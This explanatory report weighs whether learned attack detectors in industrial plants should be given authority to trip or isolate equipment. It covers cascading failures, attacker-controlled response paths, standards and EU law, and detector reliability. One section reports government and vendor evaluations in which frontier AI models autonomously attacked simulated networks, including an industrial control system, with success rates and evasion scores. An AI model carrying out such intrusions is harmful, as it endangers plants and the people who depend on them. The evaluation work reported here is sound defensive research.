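A trip protects the equipment it stops but may disrupt other equipment that depends on it. In the small industrial power plant that Khan and Madnick analysed, a gas turbine trip could affect both electricity and cooling. The turbine drives a 21-megawatt generator that supplies about 60% of the site's electricity, and the local utility supplies the rest. Waste heat from the turbine makes steam, which drives some of the chillers.

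If 21 megawatts is 60% of demand, the site uses 35 megawatts and takes 14 from the utility. Suppose a learned detector finds an attack on the generator's voltage regulator and trips the generator, which is the safe action for that machine. The following may then happen:

1. The site's demand on the utility rises from 14 to 35 megawatts, two and a half times as much.
2. The turbine stops supplying heat, so there is less steam for the chillers.
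3. Electric chillers take over from the steam-driven ones, and demand rises above 35 megawatts.
4. If the current in one of the six utility connections passes its limit, a relay disconnects it, and the other five have to carry more.
5. If they overload too, the site loses power, including the power for any pumps that keep other processes safe.

Khan and Madnick attribute the effects on steam, chillers and the electrical network to a damaged generator, but a tripped turbine doesn't supply steam either. The later overloads are possible, but a designer would have to check them against the ratings of the connections.

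If the detector takes the opposite action and disconnects part of the site's network to protect it, the sudden loss of load can endanger the generator. Khan and Madnick list such a loss among the causes of overexcitation, in which the voltage is too high for the generator's frequency and the core overheats.

The 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline had much wider effects, though people made the decision and no learned detector was involved. On 7 May, staff found a ransom note on the company's business network. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a US Senate committee in June that staff had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline little more than an hour after finding the note, to keep the malware from spreading to the systems that controlled it. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Before it began to restart on 12 May, panic buying helped to empty filling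 stations across the Southeast.

Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. That doesn't make the decision to stop wrong, because the staff couldn't have known it that morning, and a pipeline that operators no longer control can kill people. Stopping was the safe choice for the pipeline, but much of the harm fell on people elsewhere. A detector with authority could have saved about an hour on a shutdown that lasted five days, but learning sooner whether the controls were affected would have helped far more.

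Before a detector is allowed to trip a unit, engineers have to list everything that depends on the unit and check that it can cope without the unit at peak demand. Where it can't, the trip command has to include actions that protect the rest of the plant. At Khan and Madnick's site, the same command would have to disconnect the least important loads, because an attack can destroy the generator in seconds, which leaves no time to switch them off separately. If the plant supplies the public, someone also has to decide in advance how long customers can go without that supply.

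### A response path that the attacker controls

A detector may identify an attack correctly and choose the right response, yet nothing happens. Jamieson (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, examines plants where an attacker can both create a danger and disable the protection against it, using the example of a generator connected to a power grid.

A synchroniser normally connects a generator only when its voltage is in step with the grid's. If the two are out of step, large currents flow through the windings and twist the shaft. In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers repeatedly connected a 28-tonne generator out of step, destroying it within a minute. A relay that disconnects the generator when the current is too high prevents the damage.

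In Jamieson's example, the attacker starts from an internet-facing web application and moves through a badly configured server to the workstation that engineers use to configure both the synchroniser and the relay. The attacker first raises the current at which the relay acts, and then reprograms the synchroniser to connect the generator out of step. The relay measures the dangerous current correctly but does nothing, because the current is below its new limit.

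Adding a learned detector to this plant may not provide a second layer of protection. Suppose the detector recognises the attack from the currents and sends its trip command through the same relay. An attacker who can reconfigure the relay can probably also make the relay ignore that command and falsely report that the breaker has opened. If engineers manage the detector from the same workstation, the attacker can switch it off.

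The detector's response path therefore must not share an account, workstation or network connection with the equipment whose misuse it is meant to stop. For the generator, this could mean a separate wire to the breaker, settings that staff can change only at the device, and a sensor on the breaker that reports its position directly.

Jamieson proposes a way to check such designs. Analysts list the control actions that lead to a hazard, build a model of the network and its defences, and use software to search the model for sequences of attack steps that could cause those actions. A designer could add the detector and its response path to the model and check whether an intruder could reach both sides. Jamieson's team applied the method using hazardous actions from a real system, but for confidentiality the paper demonstrates it on an imaginary generator, so it is hard to judge how well the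 method would work on a large plant.

A separate path can also break without anyone noticing, because the detector may go years without using it. Regular test signals would reveal the break. If the signals stop, the detector should raise an alarm rather than trip the generator, since otherwise an intruder could stop the plant by cutting one wire. The generator has to rely on conventional protection until somebody repairs the path.

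### Alarms that the detector causes

Unlike a passive monitor, a detector with authority to act can move the plant into conditions that are missing from the detector's training data. The detector then raises a new alarm about the effects of its own action, and if that alarm triggers another action, the plant moves further from normal.

The reactor shows how this could happen. Suppose the learned detector's training records come almost entirely from steady operation near 2700 kPa.

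1. The sensor for the share of gas A is working properly, but a false alarm makes the detector replace its reading with a prediction that is a little too low.
2. The control loop for gas A opens its feed valve to make up the apparent shortage.
3. The extra gas raises the pressure, and the pressure loop opens the purge valve wider than usual.
4. The training records contain almost no hours with both valves in these positions, so the detector predicts the pressure badly. The gap between the prediction and the real reading grows until the detector raises a second alarm, this time for the pressure sensor, which is also working properly.
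5. The detector replaces the pressure reading with a prediction close to 2700 kPa. The pressure loop starts to close the purge valve while too much gas is still flowing in.
6. The real pressure rises, and the production rate departs from its prediction as well. With alarms on all three sensors, the detector finds strong evidence of a coordinated attack and trips the feed.

If a false alarm trips the plant, the plant stops for no reason. If the detector isolates the pressure controller instead, the pressure may pass 3000 kPa. The detector follows its rules at every step after the false alarm, and its log would look like that of an attack spreading from one sensor to the next.

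The loop is hypothetical and not inevitable. In simulations by Cárdenas and colleagues, pressure stayed below 2800 kPa despite 220 false alarms. But their model was accurate near steady state, and the process remained there. A learned predictor may behave less predictably once the process has moved away from steady state.

The average number of further actions that each action triggers, $m$, determines how serious the problem is. If $m$ is below 1 and stays the same throughout a chain, one initial false alarm leads on average to

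$$1 + m + m^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

actions. A detector with 31.5 initial false alarms a year would take 63 actions a year at $m = 0.5$ and 315 at $m = 0.9$. At 1 or above, the average has no limit, and in practice the chain could continue until the plant stops or the detector has nothing left to isolate. Replaying recorded data can't measure $m$, so an engineer has to run the detector in a simulator, force each action on a healthy process and count the alarms that follow.

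Networks have a similar loop. A workstation that loses its connection may try to reconnect many times a second, and other machines may start searching for it. A detector trained on quiet traffic can mistake this for a flood or a scan. Extra traffic can be harmful even without a detector. Krebs describes how a flood of data on the control network at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant locked up the controllers of two water pumps in August 2006. The pumps failed, and a reactor shut down. Any response that adds traffic, such as scanning every device after an alarm, risks the same result.

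Under this constraint, a detector that has acted cannot count new alarms from the affected equipment as evidence for a stronger action. It can still display them, and a source it cannot affect, such as a separately wired sensor, can still justify a trip. In the reactor example, the detector would have stopped after replacing the first reading. The detector is then less able to respond to a real second attack for a time, so a person should take over the decisions quickly. Training the detector on simulated records of what the plant does after each action would also help, by giving it examples of those conditions.

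### Contradictory commands

A detector with authority to act can give commands that contradict those of another controller, which a monitor cannot do. The plant then has four kinds of controller (the detector, the operators, the normal control loops and the safety system), and any two of them can give opposite commands. The timing analysis left out the safety system, but an analysis of conflicts has to include it.

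| Contradictory commands | What may happen without a priority | Which should prevail |
|---|---|---|
| The detector closes the first feed valve, and the production loop opens it because production has fallen | Gas keeps flowing into the reactor | The detector's trip, until a person resets it |
| An operator reads 2900 kPa on a local gauge and opens the purge valve, but the pressure loop is using the detector's prediction of 2700 kPa | The loop returns the valve to its old position | The operator |
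| The safety system closes both feeds because of high pressure, but the detector classifies the pressure reading as false and orders them open | The pressure passes the limit | The safety system |

Without an agreed priority, the valve may act on the latest command. If the production loop sends a command ten times a second and the detector sends its trip once, the trip lasts a tenth of a second at most. The detector may still record that it closed the valve, and an operator who reads that record may believe the feed has stopped.

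Choosing the more cautious command works for the reactor's feed valves as far as pressure is concerned, but many devices have no position that is always cautious. Stopping a pump prevents a tank from overflowing but also stops the flow of cooling water. At Khan and Madnick's site, opening the generator's breaker could protect the generator or deprive it of its load. Somebody therefore has to set the priority for each actuator, taking into account the states the plant can be in.

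When controllers send conflicting commands, a sensible order of priority for most actuators is the safety system first, then the operator, the detector and the normal control loops. Detectors that can block a relay's trip take priority over the safety system, which is a reason to treat them as exceptions and justify them separately.

The operator's place among the controllers is the most debatable. At Hatch, one of the two emergency systems that refilled the reactor began to oscillate. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the oscillations died down after operators switched it to manual control. A rule that barred people from intervening in automatic safety systems would have stopped them from doing so. But operators can also act on false information. In one of Khan and Madnick's scenarios, an attacker sends false feedback to convince the operator that the generator's voltage regulator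 is malfunctioning. The operator allows a manual override, which the attacker then uses. Khan and Madnick add that pressure to keep the plant running may lead operators to deal with such a problem themselves instead of calling an engineer.

Designers can reconcile these cases by treating adjusting a safety function separately from disabling it. Operators could adjust the flow of emergency water but not stop it while the level is low, and they could override the detector only after checking a gauge that doesn't depend on the network. The detector should not be able to cancel a command from the safety system.

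Every actuator must have one written order of priority, which the device enforces, and a controller must receive a signal when a higher-ranked one overrides it. Without that signal, the production loop will keep adding up its error while the feed is closed, and it may open the valve fully as soon as somebody resets the trip.

The number of tests is manageable. Four controllers make six pairs, and the reactor has four valves (two for feed, one for purge and one for product), so there are 24 combinations, or 48 if either command can come first. Some can't occur because one of the controllers never uses that valve. In the rest, the valve should end up in the position set by the written order, and the operator's screen should show which controller put it there.

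## What guidance, standards and law allow

No government or standards body appears to have written rules specifically for attack detectors that act by themselves. An owner who wants to let one trip a pump or isolate a PLC has to work from documents about AI in general, network security, safety systems and machinery. Most of these documents are voluntary, and few seem to have been written with such a detector in mind.

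### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

The most direct advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand.

The agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. They warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. In a table of risks, they add that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

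But another table, of established and potential uses, includes small predictive models that run inside PLCs and lists "maintaining a known safe state" as one of their tasks. That is a safety decision on any ordinary reading, and a PLC acts far too quickly for a person to approve each decision.

The two passages do not quite contradict each other. The warning names language models, which can invent facts and usually give varying answers by design, whereas a small model with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input. The table of uses also lists examples, not recommendations. Still, "such as" leaves it unclear how much other AI the warning covers, and the same entry cautions that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. Perhaps the best reading is that a small learned model may act within fixed limits set by an engineer, while a language model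 should not make safety decisions at all.

The agencies don't define how much involvement puts a human "in the loop". A system that acts only after approval clearly qualifies, and one that acts and then reports does not. A system that acts unless vetoed is harder to classify, because it depends on how long a person has to veto the action. NSA (2025), in its announcement of the guidance, asks for a human in the loop only in "critical decisions", which would leave more room for a detector to block a visitor's laptop without one.

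The network design the agencies recommend is a bigger obstacle to giving detectors authority than the wording of their guidance. They prefer that plants push data out to an AI system that has no permanent access to the OT network. A detector set up this way can't send commands back. To act, it would have to run inside the plant, as the small models in PLCs do, or have a return path that an attacker could also use.

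Several other recommendations suit a detector with authority well:

- Operators should compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true ones.
- They should set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation.
- Logs should record the AI's actions under an identity that no person or other machine shares.
- Response plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails.

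CISA and its partners go further than in the rest of the document when they suggest that software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. A learned boundary could then replace a number that an engineer chose, but the agencies give no test for when a plant is mature enough.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Its contributors included several security vendors, among them Darktrace.

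### Zero trust and automatic isolation

Under zero trust, a security team assumes that an intruder is already inside the network and checks every request for access. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written with other US agencies and published in April 2026, applies this idea to industrial plants. It covers detection, response and recovery but has no passage on automatic response.

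Its advice on isolation assumes that people will do the isolating. A response plan should state when and where to disconnect systems, and which staff are authorised in advance to do so. The agencies warn that aggressive isolation can cause a safety incident or stop production, so the security team has to agree with operators which functions can continue and for how long. They also want owners to limit carefully what security software on computers can block, because the software could interfere with operators' work or safety-critical processes.

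An engineer could turn some of this guidance into rules for a detector. For example, the agencies say that a compromised safety network may justify shutting down, but that an owner may choose to keep running if the compromise is on a disconnected engineering workstation. Both rules would fit easily into a playbook like the one Patzer and colleagues proposed.

Formal review of changes is a harder requirement to meet. CISA recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review every change before it happens, including changes to zero trust policies. A detector that adds a forwarding rule in milliseconds can meet this only if the reviewers approved the response in advance. They can approve a short list of preset responses this way. They could also review each of the 329 actions available to Mern and colleagues' reinforcement-learning defender, but not every situation in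 which the trained network might take one.

### Security measures must leave the plant working

IEC 62443-3-3 (2013) sets the requirements for whole systems in the main international series of standards on industrial cybersecurity. Under clause 4.2, security measures must not adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports it. Essential functions include safety functions, control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the process.

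This clause applies to any detector, learned or rule-based. Isolating an operator's only workstation would remove an essential function, even if the workstation had malware. Essential functions must also continue when the boundary of a network zone closes or the zone cuts itself off, so the plant must be ready for isolation. Another requirement, SR 3.6, is that outputs can go to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. Siemens's SIBERprotect works similarly.

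The risk assessment exception is the most likely way to justify a learned detector that can impair an essential function. The assessor would need figures on wrong isolations, which vendors have not published.

NIST's 2023 guide to OT security, SP 800-82, similarly treats intrusion prevention as one form of system monitoring (control SI-4), and the owner has to ensure that monitoring does not harm the plant's operational performance. The filter of Das and colleagues, with a median delay of about two milliseconds, would probably meet that condition on a water tank. Snort on the PLC that Tanveer and colleagues tested would not, at least during the flood of network traffic that froze the whole controller. The guide sets no false-alarm rate below which blocking becomes acceptable.

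### IEC 61508 on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and standards for particular industries build on it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency trip, each level allows a tenth of the failure probability of the level below:

| Level | Average probability of a dangerous failure when needed |
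|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The current edition of the standard dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says that part 3, on software, does not recommend AI above SIL 1. At SIL 1 the standard is neutral. The entry itself, in table A.2, covers only AI used for fault correction. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a safety computer rearranges its own functions after a fault, has the same ratings.

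A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it and getting the assessor's agreement. Analog Devices also quotes a more favourable passage from part 7, according to which AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels of a system. But that passage describes rules derived from a specification, so it gives little support to a detector fitted to data.

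The SIL figures show how far the published tests fall short of what a safety assessor would want. The AC detector of Saber and colleagues blocked 0.5% of needed trips, in the range for SIL 2, but the test was too small to rule out a rate of 2.4%, in the range for SIL 1. To show with 95% confidence that the detector met the upper limit for SIL 3, a tester would need about 3,000 faults with no blocked trips.

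Even this comparison is too favorable to the detector, because each range covers the complete safety function, including the sensors and the breaker. The standard also uses these probabilities for random hardware failures, and treats software errors as systematic failures, which developers have to prevent through their methods of design, review and testing. A learned detector's errors are systematic, because it gives the same wrong output for the same waveform every time. A good test score therefore can't replace evidence about how the developer built the detector.

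Voting on the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closes on 13 November 2026. The listed changes include a clarification on AI, but the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance.

BSI, the British standards body, put an earlier draft out for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*. That draft was more specific, applying the standard to "class I" software, and to "class II" software only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft of the software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, also mentioned class III but did not make clear what developers of such software would have to do. IEC's summary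 of changes to that part does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the "not recommended" rating will survive.

Some specialists expected even less than this. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation, reported that IEC 61508 had no usable information on AI and that its revision was not due to add any.

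The third edition will still leave most of security to other standards. Safety engineers will have to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but IEC 62443 sets the requirements for dealing with them. A learned attack detector that can trip a plant therefore has to satisfy both safety and security standards, though neither family was written for such detectors.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies a learned detector

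The software classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Clause 6.2 sorts AI by how a safety system uses it and by how well existing methods can show it is safe. The last column below applies the usage levels to detectors, which the technical report doesn't do.

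| Usage level | Role of the AI | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A learned detector that orders or blocks a relay's trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic that reports a worn sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A learned tool that suggests trip settings |
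| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A detector that replaces readings or isolates controllers |
| D | Outside it, and separated well enough to have no effect | A monitor behind a one-way link |

A developer can build and review class I technology entirely with existing safety standards. Class II technology also needs methods beyond those standards, and no adequate methods are known for class III. The linear reactor model of Cárdenas and colleagues would probably be class I, because engineers derived it from equations they understood. Deep-learning models are more likely to be class II or III.

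The technical report gives no way to reach an acceptable level of risk with class III technology at levels A1 to C. Level C matters most for the designs described so far, because its example is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A detector that replaces a pressure reading can do this, so keeping the detector out of the safety system is not enough to avoid the problem. Either the detector must be understandable enough for class II, or engineers must separate it so well that it cannot affect a safety function.

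The report also requires learning to finish before use at levels A1 to C, and allows a system to keep learning during operation only at level D. A detector that updates itself every night to track seasonal changes would therefore not qualify for any level at which it could affect safety.

Clause 8.2 suggests a supervisor, which can be a conventional safety system or a person, to check the AI's decisions. It doesn't assume that a human supervisor makes the system safe. In its example, a driver who can't see black ice doesn't understand why an autonomous car is going so slowly and takes over. An operator who overrides a correct trip because the detector gave no reason would make the same mistake.

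The document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to provide them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which contains the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. BSI says the scope includes how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. If the work takes much longer, the new IEC 61508 could be published before TS 22440, which the IEC 61508 draft relied on for class II.

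### One detector under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law, but it doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore not cover the rule-based detector in the clean-water testbed of Robles-Durazno and colleagues, even though that detector can stop the process, but it would cover a learned replacement with the same authority.

Suppose a waterworks installs a learned detector. Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 3(14), a safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The classification may change as the owner gives the detector more authority:

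1. The detector only raises alarms about network traffic. Recital 55, part of the Act's introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so the detector is not high-risk.
2. The owner lets it isolate devices. Its purpose is still cybersecurity, but if it wrongly isolates a level sensor, a tank could overflow. The recital points one way and the definition in Article 3 points the other. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it.
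3. The owner lets it trip the inlet pump when the level and flow readings disagree. It now protects physical equipment, and it would trip for a broken sensor as well as for an attack. "Solely" is hard to defend here, especially as the recital gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components. The detector is probably high-risk.

The software can be identical in all three cases. This is an interpretation, and no court appears to have ruled on such a detector.

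If a vendor sells the detector for alarms and the waterworks connects it to the pump, Article 25 can also make the waterworks, rather than the vendor, the provider of a high-risk system. The waterworks would then have to manage the risks, keep technical records, declare the system's accuracy and protect it against poisoned training data and deceptive inputs.

None of this rules out automatic action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to the system's risks and autonomy, including the ability to interrupt the system safely. It doesn't require a person to approve each trip, and the Act sets no maximum false-alarm rate.

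Annex III does not list chemical plants, so the same detector on the simulated reactor would have to qualify as high-risk another way. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it could do so as a safety component of a product that requires independent assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those on pressure equipment.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A detector already on the market by the date that applies to it generally comes under the duties only after a significant change in design. Giving a detector the power to trip a pump would probably count as such a change.

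### Self-evolving components under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) applies from 20 January 2027, and its definition of a safety component includes software. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but they must involve an independent assessor, called a notified body, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same requirement applies to a learned safety system built into a machine, but not to the rest of the machine.

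The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, it means a model that continues to learn after sale, so the requirement wouldn't apply to a random forest with fixed rules. On a broader reading, it includes any safety function whose behaviour came from training. The difference matters because most of the detectors described so far learn once and then stay fixed. The narrow reading also contrasts oddly with ISO/IEC TR 5469, which keeps continuous learning out of safety functions, whereas the regulation allows it after an independent assessment.

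The regulation requires machinery with self-evolving control to stay within its defined task and movement space, to let people correct it at all times, and to record data on its safety-related decisions. A detector on a bottling line could meet these conditions if its only possible actions were to stop the line or move it to a preset state. Meeting them would be harder for a detector that generated new responses. The regulation excludes high-voltage switchgear and transformers, so it probably doesn't cover most of the trip blockers for power grids.

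### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Binding? | Position on learned authority |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance on AI in OT | No | Limit active control without a human in the loop, and keep language models away from safety decisions; small models in PLCs are a listed use |
| April 2026 guidance on zero trust | No | No position on automatic response; authorised staff carry out isolation |
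| IEC 62443-3-3 (2013) | Only where a law or contract requires it | Any detector may act if essential functions survive, or if a risk assessment supports the exception |
| NIST SP 800-82 (2023) | Not for private companies | Monitoring and prevention must not harm the plant's performance |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Only where a law or contract requires it | AI for fault correction is not recommended at SIL 2 and above |
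| IEC 61508, third edition | Not yet published | The draft accepted class I, and class II with extra requirements; class III was unclear |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | No | No known way to make class III safe enough if it can affect a safety function |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Allowed, but probably high-risk if the detector can trip equipment in a listed sector |
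| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Allowed for self-evolving safety components after independent assessment |

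## The arguments for and against giving learned detectors authority

Because the law leaves most of the decision to the plant's owner, the dispute is largely about engineering judgement. Some people think a learned detector should only give advice. Others would let it act by itself if engineers limit its actions and can undo them. A third group would give it wide authority because they think attacks now move faster than people can respond.

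### Who takes which side

Few people defend the advice-only position without exceptions. The agencies that issued the December 2025 guidance come closest. They want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they also list small models inside PLCs as a possible use. Many plants seem to be stricter in practice. According to Elicha and Lopez, industrial sites have avoided automatic response mainly because a mistake could disrupt a critical process.

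Protective relays and safety systems can also disrupt a process when they act wrongly, and plants have relied on them for decades. That risk alone therefore doesn't justify treating learned detectors differently. Anyone arguing for different treatment has to show that learned detectors make mistakes more often than relays do, or at least that their mistakes are harder to predict and measure.

Detectors that only advise staff also have drawbacks. Elicha and Lopez point out that large numbers of alerts can overwhelm response teams, and that the attack continues unchecked while staff analyse each one. They therefore favour limited automatic action. Their system, EAIRS, has only five options. After an action chosen by its written rules, it waits for a set period and then restores the device's previous configuration. Patzer and colleagues, who set fixed rules about what a system may isolate, also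 favour limited automatic action, as do Cárdenas and colleagues, who meant their replacement of sensor readings as a temporary response.

Darktrace argues most clearly for wide authority, although it lets customers restrict what its software does. Among the research designs, Mern and colleagues give their simulated defender the most authority, letting it choose freely among 329 actions. Neither Darktrace nor Mern and colleagues argue for unlimited authority, so much of the practical disagreement is about how long the list of permitted actions should be.

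### Attacks by AI systems and the time a plant has

The main argument for giving detectors wide authority is speed, and AI has made it more persuasive. In August 2026, while preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that more capable models can "enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale", though it was describing cyberattacks in general, not attacks on plants.

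Some of the best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already exceeded that trend. Length here means the time a human expert would need, so the trend shows that models can do harder work without help but doesn't measure how quickly they do it.

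AISI also has models attack simulated networks from start to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of these tests, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. At first no model could complete it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos Preview both failed on the ordinary IT steps before the control system. AISI cautioned that Mythos Preview's failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking OT, and a newer version soon completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

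Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's networks are also small and undefended, and the model starts with access already gained, so a well-protected plant would be harder to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. On Irregular's evasion tests, Astra scored 52%, barely above the 51% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved so quickly that owners should not assume AI will be unable to attack a plant.

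An intruder has to get through the network to the controllers, and then the process has to reach an unsafe state. AI could greatly shorten the first stage. In the simulator of Mern and colleagues, the attacker spends about 540 hours (roughly three weeks) just studying the plant's records. If an AI system could do that work in an hour, a human analyst who needs eight hours to investigate one computer would finish far too late. That possibility is a good argument for letting a detector isolate ordinary workstations, because wrongly isolating one usually does little harm.

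But AI can't make gas accumulate faster in a vessel. Cárdenas and colleagues estimate that their reactor takes at least ten hours to become unsafe, so a person has time to confirm an attack before anyone stops the plant. An attacker might find a faster route than the ones they tested, so engineers should recalculate the worst case, but the size of the vessel and its valves still limits how fast any route can be. Where people are too slow, as with the generator that can fail in 12 seconds, a conventional relay may be enough, so the need for speed alone doesn't justify a learned detector.

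Removing the operator may also save less time than it seems. In recordings from a water treatment testbed, the learned detector in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) took about 14 minutes to raise an alarm for one attack and about 38 minutes for another. If an operator then needs 20 to 30 minutes to respond, automating the response to the slower alarm would remove less than half of the total delay.

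Scale is a better argument for automatic action than speed. An operator who needs half an hour to check an alarm has ample time to deal with a single one on the reactor. If AI lets an attacker run 20 intrusions at once against plants that share a security team, the team will need ten hours to check every alarm, and the reactor may be unsafe by then. Automatic action would help, but the same attacker could just as easily imitate 20 attacks, and detectors with wide authority might then stop 20 healthy processes. Mild actions that keep a plant running safely, such as switching to a second sensor, give the team time to check the alarms without letting the attacker cause needless shutdowns.

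### Misleading scores and changing plants

Opponents of authority argue that learned detectors are less reliable than their published scores suggest. Many papers report the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of moments during attacks that the detector flags, $FP$ is the number of normal moments it flags, and $FN$ is the number of attack moments it misses. A perfect detector scores 1. Because the score counts moments and not attacks, a long attack affects it far more than a short one.

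Koistinen and colleagues tested a graph neural network that learns how the sensors and actuators in a plant influence one another. They ran it and simpler detectors, such as an autoencoder, on recordings from 2015 that contain 41 attacks.

| Detector | F1 score | Normal windows flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.3% | 5 of 41 |
| Graph network, threshold set for the best F1 score | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 of 41 |
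| Graph network, threshold set to limit false alarms | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 of 41 |

The version with by far the lowest F1 score detected the most attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. It responds only to sudden rises in the prediction error, so it often flags the start of an attack but not the rest. The unflagged moments lower its F1 score, although one alarm is enough to start a response.

A single long attack explains the autoencoder's high score. The paper gives that attack's share of all attack moments as more than 40% in one place and about 60% in another. The higher figure fits the results better, because a detector that caught only that attack, missed the other 40 and raised no false alarms would still get a respectable score of $2 \times 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75$.

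The third version's alarms didn't always point to the right equipment either. In five of its 20 detections, the attacked component was not among those it identified as most abnormal. A person might work out the real source, but a detector with authority to isolate the most suspicious component would have isolated the wrong one in at least those five cases.

A detector's reliability also changes as the plant does. When Koistinen and colleagues applied the 2015 model to attack-free recordings from 2017, false alarms rose from the intended rate of about one every three hours to three or four an hour. Retraining the model or recalibrating its threshold on the newer data brought the rate back down. But neither version detected attacks well in the 2019 recordings, so an operator who checked only the false-alarm rate would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

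In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors on the same kind of data. They measured how unusual each detector's errors were, rather than counting its alarms, and set a limit that 1% of the normal training data exceeded. During later normal operation, four detectors exceeded the limit 78% to 80% of the time. The fifth, GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process from normal records, exceeded it only 1.3% of the time. So a plant's owner can't assume that every detector will get worse over time, or that a newer type of neural network won't.

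Frequent updating, the obvious remedy, can make a detector worse. Shi and colleagues used recent data to update the definition of normal errors for 15 combinations of detector and dataset. Their measure of how well errors separated attacks from normal operation rose in four cases and fell in 11. For GeCo on the water treatment data, it fell from 0.887 to 0.518, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One danger is that a long attack becomes part of the new definition of normal.

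Updating only the detectors whose errors had shifted a lot worked better, raising the mean from 0.751 to 0.809. But the test for choosing them used the whole recording, which a working plant wouldn't have in advance. On recordings from a batch process, only five of the 17 updates selected with the test helped.

These studies are strong evidence against connecting a learned detector to a pump and leaving it alone for years. They are weaker evidence against using a detector that engineers check regularly, since a rise in false alarms is easy to see. A decline in the detector's ability to catch attacks is more serious, because staff at a plant with no attacks see no sign of it.

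### How many clean years are enough

One could answer these doubts by running the detector at the plant and counting its mistakes. Unfortunately, rare mistakes take a very long time to count. If wrong trips happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

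$$\lambda_{\text{max}} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

A year without a wrong trip shows only that the detector makes fewer than about three a year. Showing that it makes less than one wrong trip every ten years takes 30 such years. If one wrong trip occurs during the trial, the trial must last about 47 years.

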